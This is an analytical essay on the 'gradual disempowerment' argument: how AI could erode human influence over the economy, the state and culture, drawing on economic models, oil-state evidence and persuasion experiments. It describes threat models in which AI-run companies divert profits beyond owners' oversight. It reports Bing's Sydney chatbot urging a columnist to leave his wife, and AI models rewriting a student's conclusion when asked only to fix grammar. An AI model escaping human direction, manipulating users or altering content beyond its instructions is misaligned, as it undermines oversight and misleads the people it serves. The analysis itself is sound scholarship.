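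Both results could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop isn't counted in the exposed occupation or among the unemployed. A national survey may also include too few recent graduates to detect a modest change. Together, the studies suggest that AI may be making some careers harder to enter, but they fall far short of showing the general collapse in wages that the models describe.

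### Who would receive the income

Korinek and Suh's model has a single household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so when wages collapse, it simply receives more of its income from capital. Real households own very different amounts of capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that nobody can accumulate extra brains, so the ability to work is spread across the population, whereas a few people own much of the capital.

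In an invented example, national income is 100, of which 60 is wages and 40 is income from capital. The lower 90% of households receive 65% of the wages and 30% of the capital income, a total of 51 (39 + 12). After widespread automation, national income is 300 but wages are only 15. If these households' shares of each stay the same, they receive about 10 in wages and 85 from capital, a total of 95.

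The last column below assumes that companies keep a third of capital income and that no human effectively decides how they use it.

| | Before automation | After automation | After automation, with a third retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Lower 90% of households | 51 (51%) | 95 (32%) | 67 (22%) |
| Top 10% of households | 49 (49%) | 205 (68%) | 138 (46%) |
| Under no effective human direction | 0 | 0 | 95 (32%) |

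In the middle column, the lower 90% are nearly twice as rich as before, but their share of income has fallen from 51% to 32%. Humans still direct all income, so this is power concentration, along with relative disempowerment of most households. In the last column, humans direct only about 68% of income, and even the richest tenth have a smaller share than in the middle column.

Households that own nothing would do worse than the average for the lower 90%. If everyone's wages fell by the same proportion, a family living entirely on wages would lose three-quarters of its income while the economy tripled. Replacing all the lost wages would take 45, about 16% of the new capital income, so the country could easily afford it. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also argues that material comfort needn't be the main problem, because in a rich enough economy even a little generosity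 could help people a lot. But people who depended on that generosity would have little say in how long it continued.

### Would human owners stay in charge?

In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that human wages could disappear but asks why AI systems would own any capital. If they don't, all income still goes to human owners, and AI can invest it for them at least as well as a professional would today. He thinks this points strongly to a concentration of economic power among humans.

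Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that owning today's capital may not be enough to keep humans in power. Europe's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution with most of the capital and great political power, but lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. The best returns came from factories and railways, which they didn't necessarily own and often didn't understand. They also couldn't have bought a small share of everything, because many of the fastest-growing businesses were new and paid for their expansion out of their own profits.

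Modern investors are in a similar position. A fund that tracks the stock market leaves out companies that haven't yet sold shares to the public. In 2025, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, however good their financial advice was. But rules that exclude ordinary investors would usually exclude AI systems too, so restricted access mainly favours rich people, which supports Davidson's prediction of concentration.

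Millidge also thinks the original owners' share shrinks as new entrants capture some of the gains. If they lose 1% of their share in each round of investment, they have about half of their original share after 69 rounds. If they lose half each time, they have about 3% of it after five. He thinks existing owners today keep less than half of the new value, which would make the decline fast.

This arithmetic doesn't show that humans as a whole would lose wealth. Other people overtook the aristocrats, and if humans own the new AI companies, the same process only moves wealth from some humans to others. Millidge's argument requires AI systems that can keep what they earn, and he concedes that there is little direct economic incentive to build them when more obedient systems are available. He thinks they could still appear through mistakes, malice or a gradual increase in autonomy.

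The aristocrats also couldn't own the minds of the engineers who would make their estates unimportant, a handicap that owners of AI might not share. Paul Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital* observes that people have been the most important resource in the world, and that no amount of wealth lets one generation control the next. One reader of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a reposting of Millidge's essay, imagined an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats' share of the capital came with an equal share of the industrialists and workers, all entirely devoted to enriching them. In that case, the aristocrats would probably have kept most of their share. The comparison with aristocrats is therefore weak if AI reliably serves its owners, and much stronger if it doesn't.

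Other readers disagreed about whether the aristocrats lost. Some of their heirs are still very rich, but families who kept their fortunes are easier to notice than those who lost them. A rich heir may also have far less power than his ancestors had.

Good AI advice for everyone wouldn't necessarily keep human wealth evenly spread. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses the argument that equally good AI advisers would give everyone the same rate of return and so freeze the distribution of wealth. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* explains that the rich have pulled ahead in the past because they save more of their income and can pay for better managers and a wider range of investments. AI advisers might remove the advantage in management and investment choice, but people who spend most of their income would still fall behind people who reinvest it.

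### How AI systems could come to hold resources

Legislators could let AI systems own property directly. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AI agents many of the legal rights of adults, including the rights to own themselves and make contracts. An AI system with those rights could sell its work, keep the payment and invest it.

A less radical change would give AI systems control of companies that people still own. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose an "A-corp", a company run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, but identifiable humans would have to own it so that the law could trace its actions to them. Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, currently requires company directors to be human. The proposal aims to make AI systems accountable, and Arbel and colleagues treat gradual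 disempowerment as an objection they have to answer.

AI systems might also gain control without any change in the law. Suppose AI managers run a company that millions of people own through pension funds. Instead of paying out the profits, the managers spend them on computing equipment, which they describe as an investment. No shareholder owns enough to make checking worth the effort, and few could tell whether the equipment will ever benefit them. The shareholders have delegated the decision if they could still force the company to pay out the money. Otherwise, the company belongs in the last column of the table, even though humans own every share.

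Millidge thinks this could happen well before AI systems formally own much, because owners already know far less than managers about what a company is doing. Davidson's answer would be to give shareholders their own AI advisers. That might work if the advisers can see the accounts, understand them and serve the shareholders faithfully. The dispute is then more about whether owners can get their instructions carried out than about who owns capital.

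Once AI-run companies had resources that people couldn't redirect, their share of capital could grow even if their investments did no better than people's. Suppose the companies start with 1% of all capital, everyone earns 18% a year, and the companies reinvest everything. They would then hold as much capital as all humans after about 58 years if people spent half of their returns, or after about 300 years if people spent only a tenth. Very rich people might well spend less than a tenth, so this is a reason to expect a slow loss of influence rather than a sudden one.

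Davidson suggests that AI systems might never save much because developers can copy them cheaply, and competition could then push their wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on. Critics reply that companies face competition too, yet some earn more than their costs and grow large, perhaps because customers find it hard to switch. Davidson's argument is convincing for millions of interchangeable AI workers, but less so for an AI-run company with a product nobody else can make.

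### The security of property

Even owners who can control their companies need somebody to enforce their rights, so defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument think living on capital would leave people more exposed to the state. Davidson finds this puzzling, since property already depends entirely on the state.

A worker whose savings are confiscated can still earn a living. If nobody could earn wages, anyone who lost their savings or income might have nothing, like a pensioner who loses her pension. People who owned no capital would depend on government payments even before any such loss.

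## The state: what governments need from their citizens

People who live on government payments depend on the government's reasons for making them. Kulveit and colleagues think one of the most important reasons governments serve their citizens is that they need them to pay taxes, join the army, staff public offices and obey most laws without force. They argue that AI can supply much of this instead, and that governments that need people less will serve them less.

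Governments have other reasons to serve people. Voters can dismiss governments, courts can overrule them, and many ministers and officials sincerely want to help. The dispute is mostly about whether these reasons could survive if governments no longer needed their citizens.

### What people can withhold

In rich countries, income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue, so governments gain when people are healthy, educated and employed. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

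(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε describes how strongly taxable work responds to tax. If ε is 0.5 (an invented value), the maximum is about 46% of GDP when workers receive 60% of income, but only about 5% when they receive 5%.

The government would then have to tax something else, most obviously AI companies. If it succeeded, it could become richer while needing workers less. But Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies already avoid tax by moving profits to low-tax countries. If AI companies did the same, even a government that wanted to support its citizens might be unable to afford it.

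Tax collection relies on most people paying without resistance. A government can prosecute one person who refuses to pay, but it could not prosecute most of the population, so taxpayers have a lot of bargaining power as a group even though each has almost none alone. A government that collected its revenue from a few dozen AI companies would need those companies' cooperation much more than the public's.

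Soldiers and police can check a government more immediately, by refusing orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989, a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the government found other commanders who were willing to.

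Even if some people stayed involved, automation could make it less likely that a refusal would stop an illegal operation. In an invented example, the operation needs 20 officers, each has a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that somebody stops it is 88% (1 − 0.9^20). If AI lets two officers do the same job, the chance falls to 19%. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to help governments predict unrest and break it up early. If so, the public would lose revolt as a last resort too.

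Civil servants seldom stop a government outright, but they can delay a bad policy, leak it, resign over it or interpret the rules leniently. Judges and juries have similar discretion. In eighteenth-century England, when stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house could mean death, juries sometimes valued the goods at 39 shillings to spare the thief's life, which an AI system that applied the law exactly would not have done.

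Officials have also used their discretion to treat people worse because of their race or class, so more consistent administration would sometimes be fairer. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried that AI systems will write and interpret laws too complicated for anyone to understand without help. A citizen who needs an AI system to explain her rights can't easily use them to challenge a government that relies on the same system.

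### Why governments would adopt AI anyway

Rivalry between states is one reason for governments to replace officials with AI. AI systems can also work all night and apply a policy the same way everywhere, and could eventually cost less than officials. Rulers who want more control would get subordinates that don't take bribes, build their own following or refuse orders on principle, provided that the rulers can control the AI.

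Citizens would share many of the gains in efficiency, such as faster passport processing, so this reason for adoption is particularly hard to oppose. Kulveit and colleagues accept that an AI-run state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better services while its citizens gradually lost influence over it.

Official figures give only a rough idea of how much governments rely on AI, because they count projects rather than decisions. In a 2024 survey by the UK's National Audit Office, 37% of 87 public bodies had deployed AI. The US Government Accountability Office reported that 11 federal agencies listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 the year before, and that uses of generative AI had risen from 32 to 282. These figures predate the AI agents of 2026. They also count a system that summarises letters the same way as one that in practice decides who gets a benefit, and the American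 inventories exclude national-security systems, where a loss of human discretion could matter most. The figures are good evidence that governments are adopting AI quickly, but they don't show that any government has stopped needing its officials.

### Did governments' needs produce people's rights?

The sociologist Charles Tilly is the best-known source for the first premise. European rulers needed money and men for their wars, but struggled to extract either from people who could hide their wealth, desert or rebel. So rulers bargained with them, and many representative institutions and legal rights grew out of those bargains.

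The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson emphasize the threat of revolt more. In their account, the elites of nineteenth-century Europe could promise to share their wealth with an angry population, but people had no reason to believe the elites would keep that promise once the danger had passed. Extending the vote made the promise believable because it gave poorer people lasting power over taxes and spending.

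This theory partly supports both sides of the argument about AI. If elites gave up power because they feared revolution, they might have given up none to a population that couldn't revolt. But the vote was valuable because it was supposed to keep giving people influence after the threat of revolution had passed. If it does, citizens who already have the vote might keep their influence even after they lose the ability to threaten revolution.

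Mass armies seem to have changed who paid for government. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that mobilised large armies for the First World War raised taxes on the rich much more than countries that didn't. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage mainly credit the argument that a government that conscripted poor men's sons should, in fairness, also conscript rich men's money. This argument is a moral appeal as much as a bargain, but it too would lose its force if machines did the fighting.

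Depending on people does not by itself lead the powerful to grant them rights. American slaveholders depended completely on the people they enslaved, and kept them working by violence. After the Black Death made labour scarce, peasants in much of western Europe became freer, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later tied peasants more firmly to the land. Kulveit and colleagues attribute public education to the state's dependence on its citizens, but Agustina Paglayan, one of the scholars they cite, argues that governments often built primary schools after internal conflicts to teach obedience.

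Kulveit and colleagues also mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. Singapore made similar investments, but the same party has governed it since 1959. Governments have also granted rights they had no urgent need to concede. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without facing a major war or the threat of revolution.

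The history better supports the narrower premise that governments make concessions to people who can withhold something valuable and survive the punishment for doing so. AI threatens this leverage just as much. But if moral argument and imitation also helped create rights, they might help preserve them.

### Evidence from oil states

Rentier states depend less on their citizens' work and taxes than other states do, so they offer a rough test of what happens when governments need people less. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil makes countries less democratic.

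An early analysis by Michael Ross covered 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and scored their governments from 0 to 10 for democracy. He compared oil exports, as a share of GDP, with the score five years later, adjusting for income, religion, the earlier score and a few other differences. A country as dependent on oil exports as Kuwait or Nigeria scored about 1.5 points lower because of them. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products, which employ many more people, did not. One would expect this difference if a government's need for workers affects how democratic it is.

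Other parts of Ross's analysis support the argument less. The estimated effect of oil fell by only 17% when he accounted for how much revenue governments raised through taxes on people and companies, so low taxes seem to explain only a small part of it. He also reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time.

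That comparison matters because a country may have been undemocratic for other reasons, such as a long history of weak courts, before anyone found oil there. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo applied it to data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for oil to hold back democracy. They judged that at most eight of the 53 countries that relied on natural resources had suffered politically, and that the rest were unaffected or better off.

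Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the pattern changed around 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers, or five times the rate if only countries earning at least $500 per person from oil count as producers. Many oil countries did become more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo had observed, but other countries moved further and faster.

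Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and could use the profits to fund patronage and cut taxes. If Andersen and Ross are right, a very profitable industry that employs few people poses this danger only if the government captures the profits. A government that failed to tax its AI companies might therefore escape this particular danger, although it would have little money of its own and would face very rich companies.

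Later work hasn't settled the matter. Ranjit Lall (2017) corrected for missing data and found support for Andersen and Ross. But O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on any of three measures of democracy and civil rights. Smith and Waldner's review of the field, *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), found large differences between regions and substantial evidence against a political curse.

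Oil seems to help dictators stay in power. *Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators* (2024) used the timing of giant oil and gas discoveries and found that such discoveries cut an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30% to 50%. Schmoll and Swenson write in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that scholars still don't agree that a political resource curse exists, but that there is substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule.

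*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compared each of 12 countries that had an oil boom with a weighted average of countries that had similar histories but no boom. Oil made most of the 12 less democratic in the long run, but it did not harm those that were already highly democratic.

For a citizen of an established democracy, the oil evidence is mildly reassuring. It suggests that AI revenue could entrench existing dictatorships, but gives much weaker grounds for expecting it to turn democracies into dictatorships. However, no oil state has replaced its soldiers, officials and most of its workers with machines. Oil revenue can free a government from needing its citizens' taxes, but the argument about AI is that governments might no longer need anything from their citizens.

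### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the oil comparison to AI. Their "intelligence curse" is the loss of incentive to invest in people when states, companies and other powerful organisations can rely on general-purpose AI instead. They think such organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power through votes or revolt.

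A school is a good investment for a government if educated children will later earn more and pay more tax. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that if AI does the work instead, the government will no longer have an economic reason to fund schools, even if parents still want human teachers. Roads, courts and support for small businesses could lose funding for the same reason. A government that taxed AI heavily to give everyone an income might also fall behind states that spent the money on more AI.

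Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil, because AI could replace people in the army and the civil service as well as in business. Oil also runs out or falls out of demand, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and the workers for them, but AI wouldn't run out. They suggest watching where governments get their money for warning signs. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

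A comparison of two dictatorships suggests that revenue alone doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people lived in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to threats of revolt, which led rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to build welfare states.

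Oman's example supports Drago and Laine's claim that rulers respond to threats, but they worry that AI-run surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless. They add that a ruler who buys off the public can return to repression later. Omanis also became much healthier but didn't gain the power to replace the sultan.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected to *The Intelligence Curse* that AI able to automate the whole economy would already be dangerously capable, so people would have worse things to worry about than losing their jobs. That is a reason to rank the risks differently, but it doesn't affect the reasoning about incentives. A more direct problem is that Drago and Laine treat governments almost as investors, when governments already spend large sums on people who will never repay them, including severely disabled people and the very old.

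### Norway and the pensioners

Norway is the obvious counterexample to the oil curse. It has an oil fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Drago and Laine agree that good government made the difference. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and critical newspapers, long before it found oil. They doubt that many other countries could build such institutions in time.

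Established democracies already have strong institutions, so Norway's example is more encouraging for Denmark or Canada than for a dictatorship, which would have to build them from nothing. But even with its oil wealth, the Norwegian state has continued to need its citizens. About 70% of government revenue comes from sources other than oil, most adults work, and the army still conscripts young people. Norway shows that strong institutions can manage a windfall, but not whether they could survive if the state had no practical use for the population.

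Pensioners come closer to testing that. Most no longer work or serve in the army, yet rich countries spend roughly 8% of GDP on public pensions, and politicians are reluctant to cut them. Since 2011 British governments have had a policy, the "triple lock", of raising the state pension each year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. Older people vote in large numbers, which seems to be enough to protect their pensions.

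Pensioners show that a person doesn't need a job for her vote to count. But they are a minority without economic leverage in a society where most other people have it, including those who count the votes and pay out the pensions. Nobody has seen how elections would work if the whole electorate lacked that leverage.

### Could votes and law hold on their own?

An election changes a government only if someone counts the votes honestly, the loser leaves office, and officials and police obey the winner. People now count the votes and work as officials and police, so a defeated president could stay only if enough of them cooperated. If AI systems did most of this work, whether the president left would depend much more on whose instructions the systems followed.

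Replacing people with AI could then weaken or strengthen democracy. AI police that always obeyed the president would help a president who had lost an election stay in power. AI police that refused unlawful orders might protect an election better than human officers, whom a president can bribe, frighten or promote. Somebody would have to decide which kind to build and prevent a later government from quietly changing it. Voters have the best chance of insisting on this while governments still need their cooperation.

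Gradual neglect of political rights may be more likely than a sudden end to elections. A government with less to lose might restrict protests a little, postpone a local election or let an appeal court lose its staff, and face no consequences. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests. That could help people notice such changes and organise against them, but they would still need some way to make the government restore their rights.

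### Would leaders lose power too?

The argument so far explains why ordinary citizens might lose influence over the state. Davidson largely accepts this part, but expects the people who formally control the state to keep their power.

Kulveit and colleagues think politicians could keep their titles while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and explain existing law to them. A minister can already become dependent on her civil servants, but she can question them, seek out one who disagrees or hire somebody from outside. If every adviser is an AI system and nobody else understands the department, she may have no independent way to check their advice. Rivalry between states could make the problem worse by leaving leaders less time to question the advice they get.

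Whether this would disempower leaders depends mostly on whether their AI systems reliably do what they want. With such systems, a president could need far fewer people than any earlier ruler, perhaps only the engineers who maintain the AI, whereas Stalin needed millions of officials, soldiers and informers. Those engineers would then have the kind of leverage over the president that taxpayers and soldiers used to have.

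## Culture: how ideas spread when people are no longer needed to carry them

Leaders and voters use their power according to what they believe and want, much of which they learn from other people. A change in culture could therefore alter how they use their votes and money without taking either away. Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture has stayed broadly compatible with human life partly because it needs living people to carry it, and that AI could remove this need.

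### Cultural evolution and its limit

The argument borrows from the study of cultural evolution, which the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson did much to establish in the 1980s. They define culture as information, from recipes to religions, that people learn from others through teaching or imitation and that affects their behavior. People do things in different ways, others copy some of those ways more than the rest, and the copies last long enough for someone else to learn from them. As a result, some ways become common without anyone planning it.

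People copy selectively. A cook may adopt a recipe because it tastes good, because her neighbours all use it, or because a famous chef does. Boyd and Richerson pointed out that copying successful people is a useful shortcut, but it also spreads useless and harmful habits, because the learner often can't tell which habits caused the success.

An idea that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century. They forbade sex, so they could replace members who died only by converting adults and taking in children. When fewer people joined, the sect shrank to a handful of members.

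The need for human carriers only loosely limits harmful ideas. Cigarettes have killed enormous numbers of people and are still popular, because most smokers live for decades after they start and tobacco companies keep finding new ones. An idea can last if it gains carriers as fast as it loses them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a movement ruins 30% of its followers each year, while its followers recruit enough new people to replace 10%. A movement of 1,000 then shrinks to about 107 in ten years. If AI systems also recruit 200 people every year, regardless of the movement's size, it stays at 1,000 and ruins 300 people a year indefinitely.

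A rich fanatic could hire human recruiters to do the same. But his recruiters would need food and wages, and a society would soon run short of both if most people joined such movements. This limit has protected whole societies better than it has protected individuals. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson agrees that the protection would weaken once the economy no longer needed human workers, and calls this one of the 2025 paper's best points.

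### Production, selection and speed

AI could change who produces culture. Human writers have mostly wanted to stay alive and have had to earn a living among other people, which limits which ideas they promote. An AI system doesn't have these constraints, so it can write pamphlets even for a movement that has no followers left.

AI could also change which ideas get passed on. Editors, teachers and friends used to do most of this selecting, and software that recommends videos and posts now does some of it. Scientific peer review is a newer case. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined reviews for a leading machine-learning conference, 21% of which AI had written or heavily edited. The AI reviews put less weight on whether a paper was clear and important and more on whether others could reproduce it and scale it up, and their scores were a full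 point higher on average. Reviewers who use AI may be more lenient anyway, and people still make the final decisions, but AI is already affecting which research gets published.

The third change is speed. Cigarettes became popular early in the twentieth century, but researchers didn't firmly connect them with lung cancer until the 1950s. If popular ideas changed every few weeks, people might never learn how each one had affected them. Faster change would also get rid of bad ideas sooner, so speed is most dangerous when an idea spreads much faster than its harm appears.

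Davidson accepts that AI could change culture radically, but doubts that people would hand almost all their influence to AI as a result. He argues that radical change often happens because an older generation dies, which he doesn't expect in this case. Critics answer that old people lose most of their cultural influence long before they die. They add that talking to AI systems all day could change a culture the way mass immigration does.

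These changes can happen separately, as when a newspaper lets AI write its articles but keeps a human editor. AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, combine them. The software produces one side of the relationship, its developer may train it on whatever keeps users talking, and an update can change millions of companions overnight. Companions could reach the hundreds of millions of people who use general-purpose chatbots each week, though most of those people currently want help with a task.

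### The Sydney example

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, that sometimes called itself Sydney. It told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot, but people had already shared and discussed its conversations widely online. Later models were trained on text that included these discussions, and some could reproduce the persona. Kulveit and colleagues use this as a small example of a cultural pattern passing from one AI system to others.

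The Sydney example proves very little about whether ideas still need people to spread them. People shared the conversations because they found them funny or alarming, and people chose the training data. Models can also imitate fictional characters such as Sherlock Holmes, so their ability to imitate Sydney is not unusual. The example would suggest that ideas were becoming less dependent on people only if the persona had kept spreading after people lost interest in it. It does show that one AI system's output can affect later systems, even after the developer has withdrawn the original system. This effect matters more as AI writes more of the text that developers train on.

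### How much of the web AI writes

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the public web contains text that AI wrote or edited. They ran AI-text detection software on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 snapshots of the web between January 2019 and August 2026. They used pages from before 2022, when there was little AI text online, to estimate how often the software mistook human writing for AI text, and texts of known origin to estimate how much AI text it missed.

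By August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained some AI text. The share had risen by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. If it kept rising at the later rate, it would reach half around the end of 2029. But the marketing company Graphite found that AI's share of newly published English-language articles was roughly flat from early 2025 to early 2026. Both findings could be right, because a steady AI share of new articles still raises AI's share of the whole web while older pages are mostly human-written.

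These figures probably overstate how much AI text people read, because they count a dog-walking service's AI-edited price list as much as a page that millions of people visit. On sites such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, which have the best connections to other important sites, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected sites. Small and obscure sites accounted for about four-fifths of the growth. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 articles published by 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which detected AI use in about 9% of them, mostly in small local papers. AI has therefore become a major producer of text much faster than it has spread to the places where most people read.

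### Does AI make writing more alike?

People can only choose among the ideas they come across, so a loss of variety would leave cultural evolution with fewer ideas to select from. In experiments, AI help often reduces variety. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) recounts Doshi and Hauser's finding that writers who could get ideas from a model wrote better stories, but that the stories were more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a comparison of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each extra human essay contributed more new ideas than each extra GPT-4 essay.

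AI's effect on the variety of ideas seems to depend on the stage at which people use it. In a preregistered experiment on writing metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that the metaphors became less varied as a group when AI supplied the ideas, but found no clear loss of variety when people supplied the ideas and AI only polished the wording.

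Using AI to polish a text can still change its meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three AI models revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions were small and went in various directions, while the models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, whichever company had made the model. One student had concluded that the cars' advantages didn't outweigh their drawbacks, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar changed this to say that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

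The same researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to an AI model. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were nearly 70% more likely to take no side. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would provide, because people chose how heavily to rely on the model, and those without strong opinions may have been the most willing to let it write for them.

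Outside experiments, it is much harder to tell whether writing has become more alike. Researchers often turn each text into a list of numbers, a vector xᵢ of length 1, and measure similarity as

H = the average of xᵢ · xⱼ over all pairs of different texts.

This nearly equals the squared length of the average vector, so anything the texts have in common raises it. With some of the models that produce these vectors, it rises just because the texts are long.

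Fengming Liu used this measure to argue that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments changed much less. Liu and Shu (2026) reanalyzed the same six million comments in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* and found that most of the effect came from the comments' length. Cutting a set of long comments to 150 words instead of 10 raised their measured similarity by eight times the change Liu reported. When they swapped every comment for a random one of about the same length, 81% of the difference between the two groups remained. On the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, the same test fully reproduced an apparent convergence after the release of ChatGPT.

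Liu and Shu accept that the effect in Doshi and Hauser's experiment is real. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes another analysis, covering 880,000 texts, which reported that AI made writing simpler and more uniform but left the core content the same. AI can clearly narrow what a group writes, but the evidence that it has already narrowed public discussion is weak.

Uniformity doesn't necessarily reduce anyone's influence, since school textbooks and television also made people write and speak more alike. The altered conclusions are more worrying, because writers who don't notice them will publish opinions they never held.

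### Can AI out-argue people?

The best evidence that AI can change minds comes from four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, messaged a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

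| Persuader | Average change in opinion, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About the same as coached debaters |
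| AI without limits | About 12.9 points |

The debaters took about a minute and a half to write each 54-word message, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. The AI systems' advantage seems to come from fitting in more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when the researchers limited their speed and length. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information.

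In the last experiment, volunteers could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the volunteers again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The volunteers who had talked about the charity no longer gave detectably more than others. Everyone had also been paid to give a stranger their attention for a quarter of an hour, which few people do in ordinary life. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would have a larger or more lasting effect.

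These experiments also provide little evidence about whether culture could escape human control, because people decided what the AI would argue for. They are better evidence that AI could concentrate power by giving whoever directs it more influence over everyone else.

### Who decides what people want?

Davidson accepts that AI will probably produce most culture but thinks people will still control demand if they have most of the money. He argues that people exploited by addictive AI products will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others, including the next generation, will copy people who visibly do well by choosing things that are good for them. He expects this to restrain even the culture that AI systems develop among themselves, because people will prefer to deal with systems that benefit them. An ideology that called for human extinction might have plenty of AI writers but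 very few human customers. He doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

Davidson's mechanism works best for harm that is easy to see and falls on the person who made the choice. If a man stays up all night with a chatbot and loses his job, his friends may learn from his mistake. But gradual disempowerment spreads its harm across everyone. The owner of the furniture company may look like the most successful person in her town after she hands her decisions to AI, and neighbours who copy flourishing people would copy her. The mechanism could therefore protect people from products that make them miserable and still speed up the loss of their collective influence.

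Kulveit replied to Davidson that economists usually take preferences as given, whereas culture largely creates them. Whoever produces most of the culture would then shape the demand that is supposed to restrain that culture. His example was anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who have little income beyond what Twitter pays them for posts. He thinks they influence right-wing American opinion and even Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times as rich as they are. He offered no measurements, but people with very little money can plausibly influence people with a great deal.

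Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture and so would still control what shapes their preferences. But humans also own clickbait companies, which publish whatever earns money. Each owner can control one company's output even if nobody chooses, or likes, the culture the companies produce together.

Kulveit is right that preferences aren't fixed, but producing most of the content doesn't guarantee control over what people want. The Soviet government controlled nearly all publishing for decades, and many of its citizens still wanted Western jeans and records. But an AI companion can adapt to each person, which Soviet newspapers couldn't do.

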